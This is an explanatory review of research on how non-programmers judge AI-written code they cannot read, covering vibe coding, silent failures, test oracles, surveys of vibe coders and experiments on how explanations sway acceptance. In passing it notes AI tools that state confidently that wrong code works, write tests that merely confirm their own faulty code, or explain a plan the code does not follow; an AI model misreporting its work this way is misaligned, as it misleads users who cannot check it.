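# How non-programmers judge the correctness of AI-written code they cannot read

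## The problem of judging a program without reading it

AI systems now write working programs for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. Many of these people are non-programmers, who have no training or work experience in programming and cannot judge code by reading it. They still have to decide whether a program is correct before they rely on it. To do so they use signals, meaning anything other than the code itself, such as the result on the screen, a plain-language explanation, or the AI's statement that everything works. Researchers in software engineering and human-computer interaction have begun to measure how well these signals separate correct programs from wrong ones.

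Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks an AI to build a web page that lets customers book repairs and reports the shop's takings at the end of each month. The page is running within the hour. The owner books a test repair, sees it appear in the calendar, opens the report and finds a plausible figure. The owner must now decide whether to let customers use the page and whether to order stock based on the report.

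Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI, running the result and asking for changes, with little or no reading of the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting every change unread, pasting in error messages without comment, and trying to "forget that the code even exists". He recommended the method for throwaway weekend projects, but the term soon spread to other kinds of work. Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025, and according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), it now covers both professionals working in code editors and non-programmers on conversational platforms such as Bolt and Replit. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 sources, therefore keeps two definitions. The minimum definition requires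 only that a person states the intent in natural language and an AI writes and revises the code. The strict one adds that the person reads little of the code and accepts it mainly on how it behaves. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, would reserve the term for the strict practice.

Karpathy is an experienced programmer and could have gone back to the code when something looked wrong, but the shop owner can't, so the strict form is the only option. The owner is also likely to be using a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision, so there are few chances to check on it along the way.

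### What "correct" can mean

The least demanding sense of "correct" is that the program runs. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested how often programs that run are still wrong. Uddin had an AI write 150 requests for construction-safety tools in the voices of a safety manager, a foreman and a site worker, and sent each request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 450 resulting scripts, 384 ran, and 174 of those (45%) got the safety rules wrong. The grading instructions give as a typical case a scaffold calculator that applies a safety factor of two where US regulations require four. Such a defect is a silent failure, meaning that the program runs and looks normal but does the wrong thing. GPT-4o-Mini's scripts ran most often (95%), but those that ran were also the most likely to be wrong (56%).

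The 45% figure is a poor guide to current tools, but the study's limits don't change the finding that code can run and still be wrong. The three models were small and are now old, and Uddin told them to fill in any missing number with a realistic one, which encouraged some of the errors. No users took part. Another AI graded the scripts, though its grades closely matched those of two software developers on a sample of 90.

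The owner's test booking establishes something stronger, that the page gave the right result in one case. It may still fail in others, such as when two customers pick the same slot at the same moment or when one cancels after paying a deposit. In *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models build web applications and scored each application in two ways, by its average score across all tasks and by whether every task essential to the user's goal worked in the same copy. The average task score was 88%, but only 52% of the applications passed as a whole. In one example, search, filtering and editing all work, but saved changes vanish when the user reloads the page. Someone who tried those three features and never reloaded would miss the fault. Qiao and colleagues also gave each model each request three times, and the outcomes were mixed for nearly half of the model-request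 pairs. A friend's good experience with the same tool and request is therefore weak evidence about one's own copy.

These figures change quickly. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested applications with an AI that uses a web browser to carry out tasks as a user would, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 62% of these tests. On 3 December 2026 Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 84%, even though passing a test now requires every step to succeed, rather than 90% of them as before. Vals AI changed other parts of the grading too, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. It reports that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

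A program can do everything its owner asked and still be unsafe. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 programming tasks built from 150 real security holes. The agents were told only what the code should do, and their code was then put through both ordinary tests and staged attacks. They produced working code on 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attacks on 25%. Wu and colleagues chose difficult tasks, each with a known security risk, so the share of secure code among everyday booking pages may well be higher. But ordinary use would not reveal whether a particular program is secure. For example, a program may unpack normal files perfectly but let a specially crafted file write outside its folder, and the owner would not notice because honest customers don't upload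 such files.

Defects also differ in where the mistake lies, and that affects who can find them. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) distinguishes implementation flaws, where the code fails to carry out a sound plan, from approach flaws, where the plan itself is wrong. A call to a function that does not exist is an implementation flaw. In one of the paper's examples of an approach flaw, the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI tested only $1,000. A faithful plain-language description of the plan exposes this flaw to anyone who thinks it through, because the description mentions only one price. It does not expose an implementation flaw, because the plan reads the same whether or not the code follows it. In the repair shop, a report that treats unpaid bookings as income has a silent approach flaw. If the plan was to count each paid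 repair once but the code counts some of them twice, the report has a silent implementation flaw.

### The oracle problem

People who cannot read a program can still test it, but they need a way to know what the right result is. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, the program, the output, and an oracle, which is whatever the checker uses to determine the right result. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function correctly returns no, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A checker who believes that every fourth year is a leap year would mark the correct program wrong.

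A test helps only someone who knows the right answer or has a dependable way to get it. The oracle problem is software testers' term for the difficulty of finding a reliable source of right answers. The owner knows that the test repair should appear in the calendar on Tuesday at ten, but mostly does not know what the takings should be, since a person who already had that figure would not need the report.

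Partial oracles are checks that can expose a defect without anyone knowing the full answer in advance. Testers write assertions, lines of code that raise an error when a stated condition does not hold. They also compare related runs of one program, or the results of two programs that should agree. The shop owner can make similar comparisons by hand. Twelve monthly reports should add up to the yearly one, and a week's paper receipts, totalled on a calculator, should match the report for that week. A report that passes all these checks may still be wrong in a month with an unusual refund.

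A non-programmer can also ask the AI to write the tests, but then the tests themselves have to be judged. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of AI-made oracles, the checks that decide whether a program's behavior is correct. For each study, they identified what could be cited to defend the oracle's verdict, such as a written specification, the existing code, a person's criteria, or the model's own knowledge. An oracle based on the existing code accepts whatever the code does now, so it can catch later changes but not bugs that are already there. Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal grade these sources by argument and did not measure how often each one errs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the same concern about coding agents. They argue that when one AI writes both the program and its tests, passing the tests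 is not independent evidence that the program is correct, and the user now has to check whether the tests capture what was wanted.

A non-programmer may be better placed than the AI to answer that last question. The owner knows that a wheel rebuild takes two hours, that the shop closes on Mondays and that a refunded deposit is not income. Some of this is not written down anywhere, so the owner is the only oracle for it. Virk and Liu credit the business users they studied with knowledge of their field and the ability to think critically. But these users lack programming knowledge and often the technical knowledge behind the method, such as what a statistical error measure means. In a survey of 162 vibe coders, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that every group was aware of the risks, but the ability to check depended on experience. The difficulty predates AI, as the long record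 of spreadsheet errors shows.

### The signals and how to score them

A person who cannot read the code has roughly six kinds of signal to go on.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Result on screen | Crashes, missing features, figures the person knows to be wrong | It covers only the cases tried |
| Plain-language explanation | Approach flaws | It may describe the plan while the code does something else |
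| Passing tests | Correct results on the tested cases, if the expected answers are right | The expected answers may come from the faulty code |
| The tool's claims and confidence | Problems the tool has noticed | Confident wording can accompany wrong code |
| Style, such as tidy code or a polished page | Obvious carelessness | Tidy code can calculate the wrong thing |
| A second AI's opinion | Mistakes the first AI missed | Both may start from the same false assumption |

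To compare signals, researchers need to score the judgements people make with them. The detection rate is the share of real defects that a person or tool finds. Someone who objects to everything finds every defect, so researchers also need the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct work that the person or tool wrongly rejects. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the percentage of an AI's wrong answers that people accept, and uses the term underreliance for rejecting a correct answer.

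The likelihood ratio combines both kinds of judgement into one number:

**likelihood ratio = P(accept if correct) / P(accept if wrong)**

Suppose the shop owner and some fellow traders try 100 AI-written programs, of which 60 are correct and 40 contain a defect. They accept 54 of the correct ones (90%) and 30 of the wrong ones (75%). The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, where a ratio of 1 would mean that acceptance carries no information about correctness. Of the 84 programs they accept, 54 are correct, or 64%. Accepting all 100 would have given 60%, so their inspection raised the share of correct programs by four percentage points. If a better check still passed 90% of the correct programs but only 30% of the wrong ones, the ratio would rise to 3, and 54 of the 66 accepted programs would be correct, or 82%.

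The likelihood ratio also separates a person's judgment from the quality of the AI's code. If an AI gets 90 programs in 100 right, a person who accepts everything makes the right decision 90% of the time, but has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 because they accept good and bad programs at the same rate. Better models raise the share of good programs in use without making anyone better at spotting the bad ones.

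Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, whether the confidence comes from a person or from a tool that gives confidence scores. Of the programs that a well-calibrated person feels 80% sure about, about 80% are correct. A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. A trader who said "60% sure" about each of the 100 programs above would be perfectly calibrated but would have no idea which 40 to avoid.

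Few experiments have taken these measurements with true non-programmers. Many recruit students, professional programmers, or near-novices who have a little exposure to code but cannot reliably read or repair a program.

### When checking is worth the effort

People often accept an AI's answer without checking it even when they could check. One explanation is that the mind takes shortcuts and trusts machines too readily. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people weigh costs against benefits, without necessarily being aware of it, and check when checking is cheap relative to what it gains them. As a rough inequality, checking pays when

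**chance of a defect × chance that the check exposes it × loss avoided > effort of checking**

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, recruited online without regard to programming skill. Participants picked a maze's true exit from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave only its answer, participants accepted its wrong answers more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. Drawing the AI's proposed route on the maze made no detectable difference on easy and medium mazes, but it reduced this overreliance on the hardest, where solving the maze alone took the most work. Writing the route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because the list was laborious to follow. Changing the route's colour where it illegally crossed a wall eliminated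 overreliance, though only 15 people saw that version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

On this account, non-programmers are making a sensible choice when they don't open the code, since reading it would take a lot of effort and reveal almost nothing to them. The account also implies that people will check less as models improve, because defects become less likely, even if a remaining defect would do as much harm as before. It suggests that an explanation helps only if checking it takes less work than checking the program some other way.

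The maze studies give more reason for hope than the repair shop in one respect. Anyone who looks closely can see that a route goes through a wall, so every participant had an oracle and needed only a reason to use it. The shop's owner may be willing to spend the whole evening checking a figure for March's takings and still have nothing to compare it with.

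## What non-programmers say they check: a survey of 162 people

*From Prompting to Verification*, published in May 2026 by Ahmed Fawzy, Amjed Tahir and Kelly Blincoe, surveyed 162 people who made software by vibe coding. Three groups of 54 answered the same questions about checking. Non-developers reported no formal training or professional experience in programming. Novices had done tutorials, coursework or small personal projects. Professionals had written, maintained or reviewed code for a job or for research.

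The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and grouped them by asking which description fitted them. Most had answered the same question about four weeks earlier. Of the 96 whose two answers could be matched, 71 (74%) chose the same group both times. Seventeen of the other 25 moved towards the novice group, and only one moved between non-developer and professional. The non-developer and professional groups are therefore distinct, but non-developers are harder to separate from novices. Only 46% of the non-developers said they never code without AI, so the group probably includes near-novices as well as true non-programmers.

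About 65% of non-developers used vibe coding for hobby or creative projects, and 28% used it for work, compared with 69% of professionals. The non-developers therefore probably had less at stake and less reason to check. Three quarters of all participants used ChatGPT.

### What differed between the groups

Participants rated statements about their habits from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each statement, the researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone's answers together and checks whether the groups' ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Testing many statements will produce some differences by chance, so they corrected for that too. Their effect size, epsilon-squared, estimates how much of the variation in ranked answers is associated with group membership, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives each group's median answer.

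| Statement, in brief | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.000 |
| Tests or reviews the code carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.015 |
| Trusts code without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.000 |
| Asks the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.000 |
| Runs the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.000 |
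| Asks the AI again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.045 |
| Sometimes gives up because the code is incomprehensible | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.068 |

Only the last two rows show statistically significant differences. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask again instead of debugging, and more likely than both other groups to give up. Group membership accounts for only about 5% and 7% of the variation in those rows. The researchers sized the survey to detect medium differences, so it may have missed small ones in the other rows.

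Opinions of the code hardly differed between groups, and no effect size for perceived quality exceeded 0.008. Every group, including non-developers, tended to agree that vibe-coded programs suit quick prototypes but are often flawed. On whether AI-generated code looks correct while hiding deeper problems, the median response was 4 for non-developers, 3 for novices and 3.5 for professionals.

People in all three groups said that they test or review code carefully, yet also that they usually run it once to see if it works. A professional may test carefully by reading the code and trying awkward inputs, but someone who cannot read it may have no way to test it other than running the program and looking at the result. The repair shop's owner, having made one test booking, could honestly agree with both statements.

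The groups did differ on a separate question about how often they check code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always do. Novices' answers clustered at "often", while non-developers' answers were spread more evenly over the lower frequencies. Only non-developers ever answered "never".

### Experience or practice

The researchers then examined which aspects of experience go with these habits. They ran a regression, which estimates the link between each factor and an answer while holding the other factors constant. The factors included group membership, weekly hours of vibe coding, how long the person had been vibe coding, and weekly hours of other coding.

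Once those three were in the model, group membership no longer predicted any of the three outcomes that had differed. For asking again instead of debugging, the odds ratio comparing professionals with non-developers was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. Each step up the scale of time spent coding without AI went with 15% lower odds of a stronger "yes" to asking again, and each step in time since starting to vibe code went with 16% lower odds. Only time spent coding without AI predicted how often people check. Each step went with 15% higher odds of a higher answer, and three steps with about 50% higher odds. Nothing in the model significantly predicted giving up, the habit on which the groups had differed most.

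These estimates are imprecise. For frequency of checking, the odds ratio between professionals and non-developers was 1.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.34, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a large one. The model also does not account for what the programs were for. If professionals check more because they use vibe coding at work, part of the apparent benefit of practice could come from higher stakes.

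*From Prompting to Verification* interprets its results as a "perception–action gap", in which people at every level know that AI-written code can be faulty, but their ability to act on this depends on experience. The researchers rightly offer this as a hypothesis. Their questions measured only general awareness, and people can learn from the news that AI makes mistakes without being able to find one. Asking the AI again may also be an efficient way to repair a program rather than a sign of helplessness. The groups also reported much the same thing on five of the seven habits in the table, which are meant to represent the "action" side of the gap.

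The regression suggests a more specific hypothesis, that hands-on coding and time with the tools matter more than whether people call themselves developers. If so, a non-developer who started coding a few hours a week might come to check more. But participants answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether practice leads people to check or whether careful people also like to code. The finding also changes little for true non-programmers, who have no coding practice to draw on.

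### Accounts in people's own words

The survey's questions came from an earlier review by the same team. For that review, *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) gathered 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources and picked out 518 passages describing what vibe coders do or think. Of the 132 passages about checking, 36% described skipping it, 29% testing or editing manually, 18% trusting the code uncritically and 10% handing the checks to the AI.

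That is bleaker than the survey's findings, in which the typical participant denied running code unchecked. Part of the difference comes from how Fawzy and colleagues chose their sources. They looked for signs of vibe coding such as minimal testing, and left out accounts by experienced developers who kept careful oversight, so careless behavior was bound to be common in what remained. The percentages also count passages, some of them by journalists writing about others, so they don't directly measure how many people skip checks. And the review's "skipped" category includes people who ran the program and took the absence of errors as proof of quality, who could tell a survey that they test their code.

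*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, September 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from scientists and other researchers who program, collected in July and August 2025. Each person described one recent task and how they had decided that the AI's output was acceptable. When someone wrote only "I tested it", which is ambiguous, the team counted that as running the code, because formal test suites are rare in scientific programming.

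The respondents were programmers with a median of six years' experience, and most used ChatGPT. Yet 53% of the accounts that could be analysed mentioned running the code, while 23% mentioned inspecting its output, 19% reading the code and 16% looking at a chart it produced. About 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Two people compared the answer with a second AI's. More experienced programmers did not report more checks or different ones. Since even people who can read code mostly run it and look at the result, it is unsurprising that people who cannot read it do the same.

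On a five-point scale, people's confidence in doing the task alone rose with years of programming, while their confidence in the AI stayed flat. The team estimated that the two are equal at about 3.7 years of experience, and people with less experience than that tended to trust the AI more than themselves. Applying this trend to someone with no experience is a guess, since few people in the sample had that little. Such trust is not necessarily misplaced, because a person who cannot write the program at all is right to rate the AI higher at writing it.

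O'Brien and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their own evaluation of the output, and found no reliable link between that confidence and the kind or number of checks they described. It correlated instead with their confidence in the tool (0.33, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one) and in their own ability to do the task (0.30). People who trust the AI may feel they have checked its work well regardless of what they did to check it. People may also have left some of their checks out of their short written answers.

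Some accounts describe better checks that don't require reading code. One researcher made two small data files whose correct result was easy to work out, then ran the program on them. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that use outside evidence, as this one does, from checks that rely only on the conversation with the AI, such as asking it to explain its own code. The shop owner's week of paper receipts is also outside evidence.

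### Who does well when the code is hidden

Coding practice might help people only because it lets them read the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) removed that advantage by hiding the code from everyone. They recruited 100 university students in Zurich and preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Students tried out working sample applications, such as a meal planner, then had to get Claude Sonnet 4 to rebuild or extend them using only written requests. One task used an application with deliberately uninformative labels, so that the model could not infer its purpose. A grader scored the features of each result without knowing whose work it was.

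The average score was 45% of the maximum. Performance correlated at 0.39 with scores on a computer science test and at 0.29 with grades on a short explanatory essay. After the team controlled for general reasoning ability, the computer science correlation fell to 0.28 but was still significant, while the writing correlation fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant. Together the two skills accounted for about 21% of the variation in performance, with computer science contributing roughly twice as much as writing. Good writers also wrote clearer requests, which accounted for about half of the link between writing and performance.

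So knowledge of programming seems to help even when there is no code to read. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that training may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them precise words for what they want. The study does not show whether training also makes them better at noticing faults, because one score covers describing the application, checking it and getting it repaired. Students also had a sample application to check theirs against, which the shop owner does not have. All of them had taken an introductory computer science course, so the study does not show how true non-programmers would have done.

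Students who used language models more often tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.26). The team had not planned this analysis and does not know the cause; weaker writers may rely on AI more. But the result is a reason to doubt that time with the tools is enough to do well. In the 162-person survey, too, people with longer experience of vibe coding tended to ask the AI again less often, but not to check more often.

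### What people say and what they do

The survey and the written accounts depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Participants may want to look careful, or may overestimate how careful they are. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some of it was labelled as AI-generated. Minutes after reviewing it, many participants said they had checked the labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it for longer, by as much as 60% in one complex passage, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, which suggests that they read it no more closely.

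Evidence from real use is mixed. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) observed computing students building web applications on Replit. Most of their interactions were testing and debugging, which fits the claim in the survey that people test. *Programming by Chat* (2026) classified the messages in 11,579 real sessions with AI coding assistants. Only 4% asked the AI to validate its work, while 24% reported that something had failed. The log contains only messages, so it doesn't show when a user ran the program and was satisfied without saying so. Still, the pattern suggests that people turn to the AI after noticing a problem far more often than they ask it to look for one, and they can't report failures they don't notice.

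Asking the AI to check its work may also replace checking by the person. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of experienced developers, the groups that most often asked a coding agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. People with either habit would answer "yes" on a questionnaire about checking, though only testing the work themselves adds a judgment other than the AI's.

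The survey and the written accounts cannot show how often participants noticed errors, because nobody knew which of their programs were wrong. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not score whether reviewers found them. Measuring the detection rate requires the kind of experiment Virk and Liu ran with business users, in which the researchers know where the flaws are and record who misses them.

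## Judging by explanation: marketing and sales professionals

Virk and Liu asked marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in AI-written data analyses. Their participants were closer to true non-programmers than those in most experiments on AI-written code. All worked in marketing, sales or business development in the US or the UK, had a degree, and used marketing data to make decisions at least once a month. None had professional experience in programming or data science. Eighteen of 26 said they used tools such as ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week.

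### What the participants saw

In the first survey, ten people reviewed answers to eight business requests about a hypothetical TV company. The answers were based on 27 weeks of sales and marketing data. For each request, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote code, ran it, revised it until it produced no error messages, and then described its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw the description but not the code.

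Virk and Liu checked every description against the code and edited the description where necessary to make it complete, faithful and readable for someone without technical training. They tested only for approach flaws, since a description does not reveal implementation flaws. The table gives one example for each request. A flaw is safety-critical here if missing it could lead directly to a poor decision.

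| Request to the AI | Example of a flaw in the answer | Safety-critical | Knowledge that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that help predict sales | Leaves out the delayed effect of marketing | No | Data science or marketing |
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Judges the models by a figure that is hard to interpret | Yes | Data science or general reasoning |
| Adjust the drivers of sales, within reasonable ranges, to maximize sales | Adjusts the competitor's advertising, which the company does not control | Yes | Marketing |
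| Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Yes | Data science or general reasoning |
| Explain why weeks with similar marketing had different sales | Mentions outside factors but does not discuss any, such as holidays | No | Data science or marketing |
| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compares sales only with the same week's marketing | Yes | Data science |
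| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | No | Marketing |
| Estimate the effect of more promotions or discounts | Assumes that each extra promotion adds as much as the last | Yes | Data science or marketing |

The study encouraged participants to be critical. A highlighted note with each task warned them that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. Everyone earned $8, and the three who did best earned another $6.

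### What they found and what they missed

The ten participants named 79 flaws in total, about one per person per task. Many flaws were found by only one person, none were found consistently, and some of the safety-critical ones were missed by everyone. About 72% of the flaws they named involved data science, 33% involved marketing, and 41% required neither kind of knowledge, with some flaws counted more than once. (The last two percentages cannot be shares of 79. All three fit a total of 54, which may be the number of distinct flaws.) So people without technical training can find flaws in technical work. But the 72% is not a detection rate, because the analyses had a lot of technical content and many technical flaws to find.

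The request about price shows how little expertise a flaw may require. The company wanted to know how far sales would rise above average at the best price between $800 and $1,200. If S(p) is the model's prediction of sales at price p, the answer is

**highest S(p) for p between $800 and $1,200 − average sales**

The AI calculated S($1,000) − average sales instead. The highest prediction in the range must be at least as high as the one for $1,000, so based on the model's predictions, the AI's figure could be too low but not too high. A manager relying on it might set the price at $1,000 even though the same model predicts better sales at $850. The description stated that the AI had tried one price, but only five of the ten participants noticed.

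Participants noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones. Nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to help predict sales. Most did not object when the AI explained peaks in sales without considering the time of year, although people who work in marketing know that sales are seasonal. To notice a missing step, readers have to draw on their own knowledge, because the explanation doesn't mention it. For example, the repair shop's owner might read that the monthly report adds up the price of every booking, and would have to think of cancelled bookings unprompted.

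Some participants discussed the method only in general terms. To choose between two ways of predicting sales, the AI had compared their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales. The better one had an error of about 134 million. The square root of that, roughly 11,600, is a typical error in the units of the sales data, but the description gave neither this figure nor the average level of sales, so a reader could not tell whether the predictions were any good. One marketing associate saw no obvious deficiency and called the comparison a productive idea. A chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results". Some criticisms were wrong. A real estate manager wanted the AI to use more data for testing the model than for building it, although a model usually needs to learn from most of the data.

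### Separate steps and suggested alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because they were hard to spot in paragraphs of text, or because readers could not imagine the AI deciding otherwise. They tested both ideas in a second survey of 18 people, recruited under the same criteria. Each person reviewed four answers laid out as separate steps, and four that also gave two alternatives for every step. Nine people saw each version of each answer.

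When the explanation listed its steps separately, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine noticed. Layout alone made a substantial difference only for this flaw, which Virk and Liu consider relatively obvious.

Alternatives also reduced the number of flaws people found on the requests about choosing a model and about promotions. Virk and Liu attribute this to the alternatives being technical while the flaws were simpler. For example, where the AI had used a random forest (a prediction method that combines many decision trees), it suggested gradient boosting or support vector regression. A reader who can't choose between these has more to read and less attention left for a simple mistake. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical and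 too concerned with method.

On four other requests (new variables, sales drivers, similar weeks and sudden peaks), people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin. The alternatives did not point to these flaws directly, but Virk and Liu suggest that they may have made people think harder about the whole plan. In the table, the example flaw for each of these four requests is one that people could spot with marketing knowledge. Perhaps seeing that the AI had made a choice prompted people to use that knowledge, which would help less with a problem of arithmetic or statistics. The promotions request does not fit this pattern, and with only eight requests almost any pattern could be a coincidence.

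The differences between layouts are uncertain. If alternatives did not affect whether people noticed the price flaw, a gap as large as eight of nine against four of nine would still arise by chance about 13% of the time (Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups). The comparison with the first survey is weaker still, because Virk and Liu had the AI produce new answers for the second one, so more than the layout changed.

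### How far the result carries

The surveys are good evidence that business professionals cannot reliably catch serious flaws by reading a description, since even careful, suspicious and well-motivated readers missed them. The results do not show what share of flaws such people would catch in general, because the samples are small and the researchers chose the tasks.

The surveys also don't show how much of the difficulty comes from being a non-programmer, because no data scientists took them. Data scientists might have missed many of the same flaws. Some of the flaws are also debatable. None of the ten participants in the first survey objected when the AI kept each driver of sales within its historical range. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because a company can spend more on advertising than it ever has. But the request specified "reasonable ranges", and past values are one sensible reading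 of that.

Every answer contained at least one flaw, so the surveys cannot show how often participants would have rejected a sound analysis. Without that rate, a likelihood ratio cannot be calculated.

The test was in some ways easier than real life, where no researcher corrects a chatbot's account of its own code and few people at work receive a warning with every answer or a bonus for finding mistakes. It was also harder in some ways, because participants were reading about an unfamiliar company and had only the text to judge by. At work they might recognise a wrong figure from their own sales records or ask the AI a follow-up question.

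Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a current model is much less likely to test only one price when asked about a range, but its remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied how well explanations from seven models helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones in mathematics and factual questions. Explanations from more accurate models tended to help less, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to recognise. Adding outside information, such as the results of a fact check, helped raters, but rewording the explanations did not.

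Most of the ratings in that study came from AI models. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on mathematics problems, and the students' judgements agreed moderately with the models'. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one. They could often solve the problems themselves, which a marketing manager reading about random forests cannot do.

### How explanations affect acceptance

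An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer law-school admission questions. An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer and stated its confidence. For some participants, it also explained its answer by highlighting words in the review or giving a short argument.

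Explanations did not make people more accurate overall than seeing the AI's confidence alone. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer led people to do worse when the AI was wrong. Experts wrote the law-school explanations, so clumsy wording probably doesn't account for that result. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews obvious and so learned to rely on it less.

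None of these tasks involved code. Later experiments with language models found a similar rise in acceptance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults answers to factual questions that most people get wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. The table shows how often participants accepted the answers. For the second experiment, the rates for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

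| Experiment and what came with the answer | Accepted if correct | Accepted if wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.94 |
| Kim and colleagues: links to sources | 73% | 68% | 1.08 |
| Palod and colleagues: nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Palod and colleagues: argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.28 |
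| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.44 |

In both experiments, a one-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The likelihood ratio rose slightly in both, so the explanations carried some information, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The ratio could fall below 1 in the first experiment because Kim and colleagues chose questions whose wrong answers sound plausible.

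Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments against the answer or links to sources. Either one gives the reader something besides the AI's argument for its answer. Participants in the first experiment also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one explanation, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half.

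Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less decisive, because people who saw the AI's full reasoning were equally accurate overall, at 60%, and each version had only 25 participants. Still, an argument against the answer may be more useful to a non-programmer than Virk and Liu's alternatives, because the reader learns what could be wrong instead of having to choose between unfamiliar methods. Technical skill may not protect people from poor explanations. Kaufman (2026) reports in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* that low-quality explanations made programmers less accurate but more confident.

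*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiments on data analysis. People whose work involves data rated ten claims about visits to a shopping website from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the claims, another also saw the Python code and its output, and a third saw the steps of the analysis in a readable panel. In the first experiment, with 90 participants, every claim was true. The average rating was 0.9 for claims alone, 2.4 with code and 2.6 with readable steps. More than half of the people who saw code were beginners or had no coding experience, yet seeing code raised ratings almost as much as seeing the readable steps did.

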